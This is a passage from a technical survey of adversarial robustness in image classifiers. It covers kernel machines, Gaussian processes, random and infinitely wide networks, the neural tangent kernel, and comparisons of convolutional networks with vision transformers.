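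### Gradients that lead away from the boundary

Gaussian machines have no such ripples, but a short length scale can still make an attack move away from the boundary. Suppose a machine has one feature, a positive training point at 0 and a negative one at 10, both with weights of equal size. The boundary is at 5 for any σ, so an input at −0.5 has a minimal perturbation of 5.5. With σ = 10, moving right, towards the negative point, lowers the score, and the attack reaches the boundary. With σ = 1, the negative point is too far away to affect the gradient at −0.5, so the quickest way to lower the score is to move left, away from the positive point. The attack then fails because the score falls towards zero but never becomes negative.

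*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) reports this effect in Gaussian SVMs on MNIST. With σ at about 3.2, gradient descent turned 53% of 3s into 4s within 30 steps. With σ = 1, it succeeded on only 5%. Clean accuracy was above 99% in both cases. The success rate dropped at around the value of σ where the distance between stored points of different classes exceeded the kernel's reach.

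They then built an attack for this situation. With ten classes, lowering the top score may also lower the second-highest, leaving their order unchanged. Their attack lowers the ratio of the top score to the second-highest, which gives a direction that favours the second class even when both scores are tiny. On SVMs with σ = 1, the success rate rose from about 24% to 100%. The average ℓ1 change was about 18, slightly less than the same attack needed against linear SVMs, so the Gaussian machines' apparent advantage over linear ones disappeared in that norm.

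The ratio attack requires a positive second-highest score. On USPS, another digit dataset, that score was often not positive, and the attack succeeded on 71% of images, compared with 38% for gradient descent. In their review of earlier work, Yadav and colleagues cite the finding that less smooth kernels resist gradient descent, but they do not cite the attack that overcame this resistance.

An earlier master's thesis on linear and kernel classifiers, Tony Wang's *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings* (2021), also concluded that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues attribute their different result to proper tuning. However, they also found that shorter length scales often raised the measured robustness of Laplacian machines, as one would expect if short length scales were making the attack fail.

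The same pattern also has a more favourable explanation. As σ shrinks, the closest training point increasingly dominates the sum, so a kernel machine with weights of similar size behaves like 1-NN, which really is more robust than an ordinary convolutional network on MNIST. A kernel machine with a short length scale may therefore have misleading gradients and still be fairly robust.

### Attacks that could settle the question

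Yadav and colleagues' two main attacks both raise the cross-entropy loss, which can be a poor way to find adversarial examples when scores are small. Suppose ridge regression gives the true class a score of 1, its nearest competitor 0.5 and eight other classes 0. The corresponding probabilities are about 22%, 13% and 8% each. The gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so the nearest competitor gets only 17% of the weight on wrong classes, and the rest goes to classes that are harder to reach.

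Testing with SPSA does not rule this problem out. SPSA estimates the gradient of a loss from steps of at most 0.001 per pixel, so it can work despite fine ripples in the loss, but if the true gradient leads away from the boundary, SPSA moves the input that way too. For Gaussian logistic regression, the published comparison with SPSA also covers Fashion-MNIST and QMNIST but omits KMNIST, the source of the 73.4% figure.

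A better test would attack each wrong class in turn, using the difference or ratio between its score and the true class's score. The attacker could also compute gradients on the same machine with a longer length scale, then gradually shorten the length scale. In the example with one feature, following the gradient for σ = 10 leads to the boundary of the machine with σ = 1. Square Attack and HopSkipJump don't need the model's gradients. HopSkipJump also starts from an input that the model already misclassifies, so it cannot get stuck on the correctly classified side of the boundary.

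The easiest test may be transfer, which needs no new attack. If images that fool Gaussian ridge regression at 40/255 also fooled the logistic version more than 26.6% of the time, the logistic version's measured accuracy of 73.4% would be too high. Exact adversarial examples for 1-NN would also be good images to transfer, especially to models with short length scales. The study also tests budgets only up to 55/255. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey, so a measured accuracy well above 10% on ten equally common classes would prove that the attack was failing.

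Adversarially trained kernel machines need the same tests. Yadav and colleagues train them with a penalty of ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁ at each training point, which approximates the worst change in score that an ℓ∞ attacker could cause. On KMNIST, clean accuracy was 88.4% and robust accuracy was 82.4% at 20/255. On Fashion-MNIST, training took about 24 hours, compared with 12 minutes for an adversarially trained LeNet. A small gradient at the training points does not guarantee that the decision boundary is far away, because the score may fall steeply a little farther out. Hein and Andriushchenko also use a gradient penalty, applied to the differences between the gradients of class scores, but they compute a certified distance for the resulting classifier.

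### What predictive variance adds

A Gaussian process uses a kernel to describe which functions are plausible before seeing any data, and the training points then narrow them down. For each input it gives a mean prediction and a variance, which measures how much the remaining plausible functions disagree. In regression, the mean is the same as the score from kernel ridge regression, so the certificate applies to it directly. The variance is

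v(x) = K(x, x) − kᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹k,

where k lists the similarities between x and the training points, G lists those between the training points themselves, and λ is the assumed noise in the labels. With one training point and no noise, v(x) is 1 − K(x, x₁)². For a Gaussian kernel, this is about 0.01 at a distance of 0.1σ and 0.63 at a distance of σ.

The variance does not by itself make the label more robust. With two classes, a Gaussian process classifier usually turns the mean and variance into a probability that crosses 50% exactly when the mean crosses zero, so a larger variance moves the probability towards 50% but leaves the predicted label unchanged. The variance helps only if the system can withhold a label when the prediction is uncertain.

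Even then, small perturbations are hard to detect. In the regression formula, the standard deviation √v(x) is the distance from φ(x) to the nearest combination of the training vectors, with an extra term for noise. It cannot change by more than φ(x) moves, which for a Gaussian kernel is at most r/σ. With σ = 2, a perturbation of length 0.2 changes the standard deviation by at most 0.1, on a scale where it equals 1 far from all data. The kernel's smoothness therefore limits the change in standard deviation as well as the attacker's effect on the score. Variance is better suited to detecting inputs that lie far from the training data. In this formula it does not depend on the training labels, so it can be low between two classes that lie close together.

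Experiments have combined this idea with deep networks. In *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017), Bradshaw and colleagues replaced the top of a network with a Gaussian process and reported that the hybrids "appear to be more robust" to adversarial examples. The hybrids were also less certain on images from unfamiliar domains. *How Wrong Am I?* (2017) examined how adversarial examples affect the uncertainty of Gaussian process classifiers, and whether examples made on other models transfer to them. Transferred examples are an easy test for a variance-based detector, because the attacker has not tried to keep the variance low. An adaptive attacker would look for inputs that are misclassified with low variance.

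In *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019) treat the main threat as an attacker who alters a confidently classified input so that the classifier confidently misclassifies it. They derive a bound on such attacks that holds over the whole input domain, not only around the inputs in a test set, and adjust the classifier to make the bound as strong as possible. An attacker can still change the label of an input near the decision boundary, but the classifier would already have had low confidence in its classification of that input.

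*Robustness bounds on the successful adversarial examples in probabilistic models* (2024) gives a probabilistic guarantee, an upper bound on the chance that an adversarial example succeeds against a Gaussian process. Under the conditions of one theorem, the bound is highest for the two training points of opposite classes with the greatest kernel similarity. With a Gaussian kernel, these are the closest such pair, so a single mislabelled or ambiguous training point can weaken the guarantee, much as noisy labels make 1-NN fragile.

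## Random and infinitely wide neural networks

A neural network's adversarial vulnerability could come from its layers, its data or its training. An untrained network has random weights and has seen no data, so if a tiny perturbation changes its output, neither data nor training can be the cause. Since such a network has no true labels to get wrong, an adversarial example is a small change to the input that flips the sign of the output.

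### Why one step flips the sign

Consider a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x).

The activation ψ could be a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative values to zero. Each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and the entries of each wⱼ are normally distributed with variance 1/d. The input has length √d, so a typical feature has size 1.

Each wⱼ·x then has variance 1, whatever d is. The sum adds m such terms with random signs, so it has size about √m, and dividing by √m gives an output of order one. The gradient is

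∇f(x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ ψ′(wⱼ·x) wⱼ.

Each wⱼ has length about 1 and a random direction, so by the same reasoning the gradient also has length of order one. If the gradient stays nearly constant, a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, which is also of order one, brings the output to zero. A colour photograph with 150,528 values has length 388 on this scale, so the step is about 0.3% of the photograph's length.

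The gradient of a ReLU network changes only when neurons switch on or off. A step of length 1 turns the input by about 1/√d radians, and the probability that a random neuron switches is that angle divided by π. For d = 784, only about 1.1% of neurons switch. The proofs need more care because the direction of the step depends on the same random weights.

### Random networks of different widths and depths

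In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with random weights and fixed depth, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for any fixed input x, following the gradient over a distance of ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as the input dimension d grows. The same is therefore true of most inputs from any data distribution, even one on which some other classifier is robust.

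Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough for networks with one hidden layer, without requiring layer widths to shrink. Their theorem for ReLU networks covers widths m from about d log²d to exp(d^0.24), where d is the input dimension. Their theorem for smooth activations covers large widths that grow more slowly than exponentially in d. In simulations with d and m above 50, one step flipped the sign of the output for every sample. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, but needed larger d and m. For ReLU networks, a step along Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ also works. This direction does not depend on the input, so it can be used for nearly all inputs.

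Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, provided that the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. However, their bound on the perturbation grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that, with probability at least 0.9, a suitably wide network with at least d³ layers gives almost the same output for every input of a given length, so it has no adversarial examples. This happens because each random layer makes different inputs more alike. If two inputs are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between them is expected to rise from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

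The limits on width left open whether exponentially wide networks might be robust. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved that they are not. Their result covers almost any activation and networks of fixed depth whose widths grow without limit at any rate. Earlier proofs showed that the network is nearly linear in a whole ball around the input, whereas this one needs near-linearity only along the gradient. The result also covers the infinite-width limit, in which an untrained network is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. However, the scale of the input can matter. For example, if every neuron computes max(t − 1, 0), inputs much shorter than √d activate almost none of the neurons, and a small perturbation does not change the output.

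These theorems support the linearity hypothesis for untrained networks. A random linear function has the same weakness, and a network's random layers do not remove it. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear to fail for the same reason. Daniely and Schacham attacked trained networks on even and odd MNIST digits, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This fits the theory but does not show that near-linearity is the cause.

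### Gradients that grow with the image

The strength of an ℓ∞ attack depends on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) that at initialisation this norm grows as √d, where d is the input dimension, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Standard initialisation gives a neuron's d weights a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps the output at the same scale for any d, so their ℓ1 norm is about √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the average weight size fixed.

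In a deeper ReLU network, standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron. This variance exactly offsets the number of paths through the network, so fully connected and convolutional networks give the same result. The proof does not cover residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Average pooling, which replaces groups of values with their mean, makes the gradients smaller.

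To test whether the effect persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which increased √d up to eightfold. They used ordinary training on convolutional networks with nearly the same structure at each size. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became easier to fool with image size, while clean accuracy stayed the same.

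As with linear classifiers, duplicating pixels does not necessarily make a network easier to fool in ℓ∞, so the larger networks' extra vulnerability must come from initialisation and training. Adversarial training at first made vulnerability less dependent on image size with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but accuracy began to fall around the point where the dependence disappeared.

During training, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks may return to gradients like those at initialisation on inputs away from the training points. If so, the theorems about random networks may partly describe trained ones.

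### Training at infinite width

Theorists can also analyse training exactly if the network is infinitely wide. With so many weights and a small learning rate, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. The output then depends almost linearly on the weights w, and training with squared error becomes regression with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

Θ(x, z) = ∇_w f(x) · ∇_w f(z).

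Two inputs are similar under this kernel if the same small change to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. After training for time t with learning rate λ on inputs X with labels Y, the average output over random initialisations is

fₜ(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (I − e^(−λΘ(X, X)t)) Y.

Training fits the components of the labels along the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X) at different speeds. By time t, it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λμt) of the component with eigenvalue μ. When λt = 0.1, that fraction is 63% for μ = 10 but only 1% for μ = 0.1.

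Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, turned each eigenvector into a feature, a function that can classify inputs by its sign. A feature is useful if it predicts the label better than guessing, and robust if an attack cannot reduce its accuracy to about zero. They found that robust features mostly belong to the largest eigenvalues, so training learns them first. Other features were useful but not robust. Features with smaller eigenvalues may be less robust because fitting them increases ‖f‖ more, which shrinks the certified distance for kernel machines. Fitting one unit of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ adds 1/μ to ‖f‖², which is 0.1 for μ = 10 and 10 for μ = 0.1.

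The top features looked similar across seven kernels from different architectures. This supports the view that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data, although all seven kernels came from neural networks. A classifier that used only the robust features of an ordinary model was not robust, so stopping training early is unlikely to solve the problem fully.

The formula for fₜ does not contain the weights of any particular network, so an attacker who knows the architecture and training data can compute adversarial examples before training begins. Tsilivis and Kempe did this with a single sign step, and the resulting images also fooled wide two-layer networks trained on tasks from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

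This evidence comes from networks with small learning rates, whose kernel hardly changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe tracked the kernel in practical networks, where it does change, and found that it changed faster under adversarial training than under ordinary training, gave more weight to robust features and then settled sooner.

### Robustness and the number of parameters

Wider networks also have more parameters, which could let them fit the data more smoothly. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on how many parameters this takes, called the universal law of robustness. Suppose n training inputs of length about 1 are spread across d dimensions, and their labels contain some noise. If a model with p parameters of reasonable size fits part of that noise, its output must change at a rate of at least about √(nd/p) somewhere. A model can memorise n labels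 with only about n parameters, but the rate is then at least about √d, or 28 for MNIST. Lowering this bound to about 1 takes nd parameters, or 47 million for MNIST's 60,000 images, ignoring constant factors.

Having nd parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure that training finds one. *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari et al., 2023) shows that random-feature models stay non-robust however wide they are, but that NTK models can be robust with about nd parameters if their activation is even (it gives t and −t the same value). Hamed Hassani and Adel Javanmard found in 2022 that adding many random features can even increase an adversarially trained model's error under attack. Yadav and colleagues measured rising robustness as they added random features, but robustness can rise with width and still level off at a low value.

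A rough calculation shows why the activation matters. Take n training inputs xᵢ of length √d, nearly at right angles to each other, with n no larger than d and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. If the kernel K is about 1 between an input and itself and much smaller between different inputs, the fitted function is roughly Σᵢ yᵢK(x, xᵢ). With random features built from ReLUs instead of waves, K has a linear term proportional to x·xᵢ/d, which contributes a gradient proportional to

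Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ / d.

This vector has length √(n/d), so moving the input by about √(d/n) brings a score of about 1 to zero. With 100 training inputs, that distance is a tenth of the input's length. With an even activation, the NTK has the same value at x and −x, so it has no linear term. The next possible term is proportional to (x·xᵢ/d)², and its gradient has length of order 1/√d, so the attacker has to move the input by a distance comparable to the input's length.

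### Fragile solutions chosen by gradient descent

The direction Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ is also a weak point when gradient descent trains the hidden layer. In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi and colleagues (2022) prove that two-layer ReLU networks can end up fragile even though robust networks of the same size exist. They assume that the training inputs are nearly orthogonal. The weights of every hidden neuron that raises the score then point partly along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, while those of every neuron that lowers it point partly the opposite way. A single perturbation can therefore weaken all the contributions toward a class while strengthening those against it.

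According to Montanari and Wu's summary, the result assumes that the trained network classifies every training input correctly and that there are at most √d training inputs. For images the size of MNIST digits, the limit is only 28 training inputs.

Spencer Frei and colleagues studied clustered data, where the number of training inputs can be larger. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes the implicit bias of gradient descent as a "double-edged sword", because training reaches perfect clean accuracy but not the robustness that other networks achieve on the same data. The paper proves that each hidden neuron learns a weighted average of the cluster features in a similar setting.

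An example shows why averaging is fragile. Let d = 10,000 and take 100 cluster centres μⱼ, each of length 100 and at right angles to the others. Half of the clusters are positive and half negative. Each input is a centre plus random noise of variance 1 per feature, so the noise also has length about 100. One network averages the centres of each class:

f(x) = [Σ₊ μⱼ·x/d]₊ − [Σ₋ μⱼ·x/d]₊,

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the positive and negative clusters, and [·]₊ is a ReLU. At a positive centre, the score is 1 − 0 = 1. The noise typically changes each sum by only 0.07, so clean accuracy is almost perfect.

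An attacker who subtracts (1/100) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ from the positive centre moves it a distance of only 10. This lowers the first sum from 1 to 0.5 and raises the second from 0 to 0.5, so the score falls to zero. Random noise ten times as long almost never changes the label.

Another network gives each cluster its own neuron:

g(x) = Σⱼ yⱼ [2μⱼ·x/d − 1]₊.

The score at a positive centre is again 1, and clean accuracy is again almost perfect. A perturbation shorter than 50 changes every μⱼ·x/d by less than 0.5, so the correct neuron stays on and all the others stay off. This network therefore withstands perturbations five times as long as the one that fools the averaging network. Its robustness does not come from having more neurons, since 100 neurons could also compute f, using 50 copies of each averaging neuron with smaller output weights.

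Gradient descent tends to favour functions that separate the training data with small weights. One measure of a network's weights multiplies the length of each neuron's input weight vector by the size of its output weight and sums the results. The total is 0.14 for the averaging network and 2 for the network with separate neurons, even without counting the biases. Training for clean accuracy alone does not favour the larger weights. Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget of 30 would favour them, because the averaging network fails at that budget and the separate neurons do not.

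*Feature Averaging* argues that this bias is a key cause of fragility in deep networks. This claim goes well beyond the example, since real images do not form clusters at right angles and practical networks have many layers. Training a network on finer labels, such as dog breeds, and merging them into "dog" afterwards could test the claim. A network that averaged all the breeds could not tell them apart, so if averaging is an important cause, the merged classifier should be harder to fool than one trained on "dog" alone.

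## Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A fully connected network has a separate weight for every pixel, so learning to recognise a cat in one corner of an image does not help it recognise a cat in another corner. Convolutional networks and vision transformers avoid this by applying the same weights to many small regions. They differ in how they combine the regions.

### From pixels to a decision

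A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. For example, a filter with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column gives a large value wherever dark turns to light from left to right. The layer applies many filters and passes the results through an activation such as a ReLU. Later layers apply filters to these results, so each of their values depends on a larger part of the image. At the end, most modern networks average each filter's output over all positions (global average pooling), and a linear classifier turns the averages into one logit per class.

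A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16, each with 768 values. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds another vector that encodes the patch's position. Each layer then mixes the patches by self-attention. For every pair of patches i and j it computes a score from their vectors, and it converts the scores into weights

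aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

Patch i receives a weighted average of information from all patches, with weights aᵢⱼ. A small fully connected network then processes each patch vector separately. After the last layer, a linear classifier computes the logits from a summary vector.

A single attention layer can connect opposite corners of an image, while a network with small filters needs many layers to do so. MLP-Mixer, a third design, also uses patches but mixes them with fully connected layers, whose weights do not depend on the image.

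### A white dot and a black dot

Global average pooling makes a convolutional network's output depend little on where an object is. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this shift invariance can make a network easier to fool. Their example has two classes with one image each. Both images have d pixels and are grey (0) except for one pixel in the same place, which is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other.

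A linear classifier that can weight pixels separately puts a weight of 1 on the dot's pixel and 0 on all others. The white dot then has a score of 1, and the weight vector has length 1, so the ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 1. To reach it, an attacker has to turn the dot grey, which removes the only difference between the classes.

Now suppose the classifier must recognise a white dot at any position. With no bias, the score of a white dot at pixel j is the weight wⱼ, so every weight must be positive. If the weight vector has length 1, its smallest entry is at most 1/√d, and only equal weights reach that value. The best such classifier therefore adds up the brightness of the whole image, and each dot is 1/√d from the boundary, or about 0.036 for an image of 28 × 28 pixels. An attacker can reach the boundary by darkening every pixel by 1/784, which leaves the dot clearly white.

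Here too, the change in distance depends on the norm. By the dual-norm formula, the ℓ∞ distance falls from 1 to 1/d, but the ℓ1 distance is 1 for both classifiers.

Singla and colleagues prove that infinitely wide two-layer networks without biases behave in the same way when trained on this pair. The fully connected network uses the dot's pixel, and the convolutional network with global average pooling uses total brightness. In their experiments, the distances for ordinary trained networks were close to these predictions.

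However, shift invariance does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Suppose a network adds the value of the brightest pixel to that of the darkest. Its score is 1 for a white dot at any position and −1 for a black one. To bring the white dot's score to zero, an attacker has to lower the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5, an ℓ2 change of about 0.71 at any image size. A convolutional network can compute this score with one-pixel filters if it takes the maximum over all positions instead of the average. The fragility in the earlier example therefore comes from adding up evidence over the whole image, which lets an attacker add up tiny changes as well.

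Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, trained three networks of similar size to tell a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an ℓ2 change of 12.6 to fool the convolutional network, 25.1 to fool the fully connected one and 27.8 to fool the transformer. The perturbation for the convolutional network repeated the other class's stripe all over the image, while the one for the fully connected network had a single stripe in the centre. A second attack needed a change of 60.0 to fool the transformer, more than twice as much as the first, so using it alone would have exaggerated the transformer's advantage.

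### Shift invariance in real networks

In the clearest test on real data, Singla and colleagues varied shift invariance and little else. They trained networks with 1,000 filters, each as large as the image, on MNIST. Without padding around the image, each filter fits in only one position, so the network is fully connected. Full padding lets each filter slide over every position. Random shifts left the predicted label unchanged for 18% of images without padding and 98% with full padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

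Comparisons of larger networks agree with this result but are harder to interpret. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an older convolutional network, gave the same label after 35% of shifts, while every ResNet did so after more than 75%. AlexNet's accuracy fell more slowly as the perturbation budget grew, but started from a lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a transformer was more robust than a ResNet with similar pretraining. The transformer's consistency under shifts was 83.5%, compared with 87.2% for the ResNet. A difference this small seems unlikely to explain the robustness gap, especially since the models differ in many other ways.

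The harm also depends on the data. In one synthetic task with 2,000 features, each class contained 50 random vectors at right angles to each other. The mean ℓ2 distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a convolutional one. In another task, one class contained sine and cosine waves of odd frequency and the other contained those of even frequency. The convolutional network was more robust in this task, with a distance of 0.272 compared with 0.129 for the fully connected network.

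Shifting affects the data differently in the two tasks. Shifted copies of a random vector point in many new directions, so a shift-invariant network has to separate classes that are much more varied. A shifted sine wave is only a mixture of the sine and cosine waves already in its class. Singla and colleagues tentatively conclude that shift invariance reduces robustness when the shifted copies bring the classes closer together. In a third task, they moved the classes apart without removing any dimensions from the data, and a fully connected network became more robust.

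### The early lead of transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran AutoAttack on published ImageNet models. None of the models had adversarial training, and the budgets were small. The smallest, 0.001 in ℓ∞, is about a quarter of one grey level out of 255. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | Design | Clean | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 |
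|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | transformer | 77.6 | 48.1 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | transformer | 75.7 | 39.8 | 5.4 |
| ViT-SAM-B/16 | transformer, different training | 76.7 | 59.8 | 26.0 |
| Swin-S/4 | transformer with local attention | 81.8 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | MLP-Mixer | 73.8 | 34.5 | 3.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | convolutional | 77.6 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional, modern design | 82.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |

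ViT-S/16 and the ResNet have the same clean accuracy, so clean accuracy does not explain their 35-point gap at the smallest budget. The ViT was pretrained on 14 million images, but two convolutional networks pretrained on even larger collections scored only 6.5% and 8.1%. At a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual 8/255, every model was at or near zero.

Differences among the transformers are larger than the gap between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet. ViT-SAM-B/16 has the same architecture as ViT-B/16, but its training favoured weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and its robust accuracy was 20 points higher. Swin-S/4, which restricts attention to small windows, did worse than the ResNet, although it had seemed more robust under 40-step PGD, with an accuracy of 40.0% compared with the ResNet's 28.2%.

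Benz and colleagues also found transformers and MLP-Mixer more robust at small budgets. With 20-step PGD at 0.3/255, the error rate was 63.6% for ViT-B/16, 63.4% for MLP-Mixer-B/16 and 86.3% for ResNet-50. At 3/255 it was above 99% for every model.

At 0.1/255 the order partly reversed. A large ViT trained only on ImageNet's standard training set had an error rate of 44.9%, while ResNet-50 had 35.8%. But these rates include images that the models mislabel without an attack, which were 20.8% for the ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet. The attack raised the ViT's error rate by 24.1 points and the ResNet's by 28.8, so the reversal comes from the ViT's lower clean accuracy.

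Benz and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted labels. It needed a mean ℓ2 change of 7.41 to fool ViT-L/16, more than four times the 1.74 it needed for ResNet-50. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients, needed only 0.46 for ViT-L/16 and 0.37 for ResNet-50. Most of the transformer's apparent advantage under the Boundary Attack therefore reflects how poorly that attack works on it. MLP-Mixer was extremely vulnerable to universal perturbations, each of which fools a classifier on many images.

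### Fine patterns and smoothed classifiers

Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' greater robustness to their weaker reliance on high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. They made perturbations with PGD and kept only the low or only the high frequencies. At a budget of 0.01, the ResNet and ViT-B/16 had similar accuracy under the low-frequency part (59.0% and 55.8%), but under the high-frequency part the ResNet had 3.3% and ViT-B/16 had 33.4%. Placing convolutional layers in front of ViT-B/16 raised its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but reduced its accuracy under the high-frequency part to 7.3%.

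The low-frequency figures may be too high because the perturbations were filtered after the attack had finished. An attack that searches only among low frequencies could find much more harmful perturbations. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks on transformers work through low and middle frequencies. Resistance to fine, high-frequency patterns therefore gives only partial protection. The paper recommends that work on adversarially trained models pay more attention to low and middle frequencies.

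Shao and colleagues also obtained certificates by randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes some of it with a trained denoiser, classifies the copies and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common labels have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, this distance is about 0.32. The probabilities are estimates from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

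At an ℓ2 distance of 0.4, the certified accuracy was 44.2% for ViT-S/16 and 31.4% for a ResNet-50. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.001 allows an ℓ2 change of at most 0.39 on these images, so both figures are also lower bounds on the smoothed classifiers' accuracy under that budget. Their certified accuracies differ by 13 points, compared with 35 points between the original networks under AutoAttack. Part of the remaining gap may come from the denoiser, which was harder to train for ResNets. On noisy images after denoising, the ViT was 64.8% accurate and the ResNet 47.8%.

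### Matched training and attacks on patches

Shao and colleagues chose to compare models that different teams had tuned separately, because a single training recipe might suit one architecture better than another. This is a reasonable way to compare published models, but it cannot separate the effect of architecture from the effect of training.

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared more closely matched models. DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, had a clean accuracy of 76.8% on ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights had 76.9%. When the researchers trained the ResNet with parts of the transformer's training recipe, the two were about equally robust to adversarial perturbations. The transformer still did better on images from outside the training distribution, so that advantage does not depend on adversarial robustness.

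This result and the 20-point difference between the two versions of ViT-B/16 both suggest that much of the early gap came from training. Adding parts of the transformer's design to a convolutional network helped less in Shao and colleagues' tests. ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network with larger filters and other features taken from transformers, was only 2.7 points more robust than the ResNet under AutoAttack at the smallest budget.

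The ranking can also change with the kind of attack. In a patch attack, the attacker may change one small region by any amount but must leave the rest of the image alone. One 16 × 16 patch is about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image, so a patch attack is closer to an ℓ0 attack than to an ℓ∞ attack.

Self-attention could give an attacked patch great influence. If all 196 patches have equal scores, each receives about 0.5% of the weight. If an attacker raises the score of one patch by 8, its weight rises to e⁸/(e⁸ + 195), or about 94%, leaving about 6% for the rest of the image. Global average pooling has fixed weights, so an attacker cannot increase a region's weight but can still make the values inside that region very large.

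In 2022, Yonggan Fu's and Jindong Gu's teams attacked single patches and the attention mechanism, and some of the earlier robustness rankings reversed. Bai and colleagues had found convolutional networks and transformers about equally robust to patch attacks under matched training. A transformer's resistance to tiny changes across the whole image is therefore poor evidence that it will resist large changes in one place.

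### Adversarial training and the size of a class region

Ordinary convolutional networks and vision transformers both have almost no robust accuracy at the usual perturbation sizes, so comparing them is informative only after adversarial training. Shao and colleagues report that adversarial training also works on vision transformers. Training and other details can make a very large difference within one family. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite RobustBench results of 43.21%, 60.04% and 71.07% for three adversarially trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Attributing a gap of 10 or 20 points to architecture would require comparing a transformer with a convolutional network trained on the same data and with the same effort.

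Salvatore and colleagues propose that the networks share a geometric problem. For each class, they consider all inputs to which a network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample this region, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability is high enough. They then measure how many directions the samples spread over with the participation ratio,

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²,

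where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3.

On CIFAR-10, where images have 3,072 values, the participation ratio of a class region was about 3,060 for an ordinary convolutional network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, it was over 130,000 for a ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large comes close to every image, so a small perturbation is enough to move an image into it.

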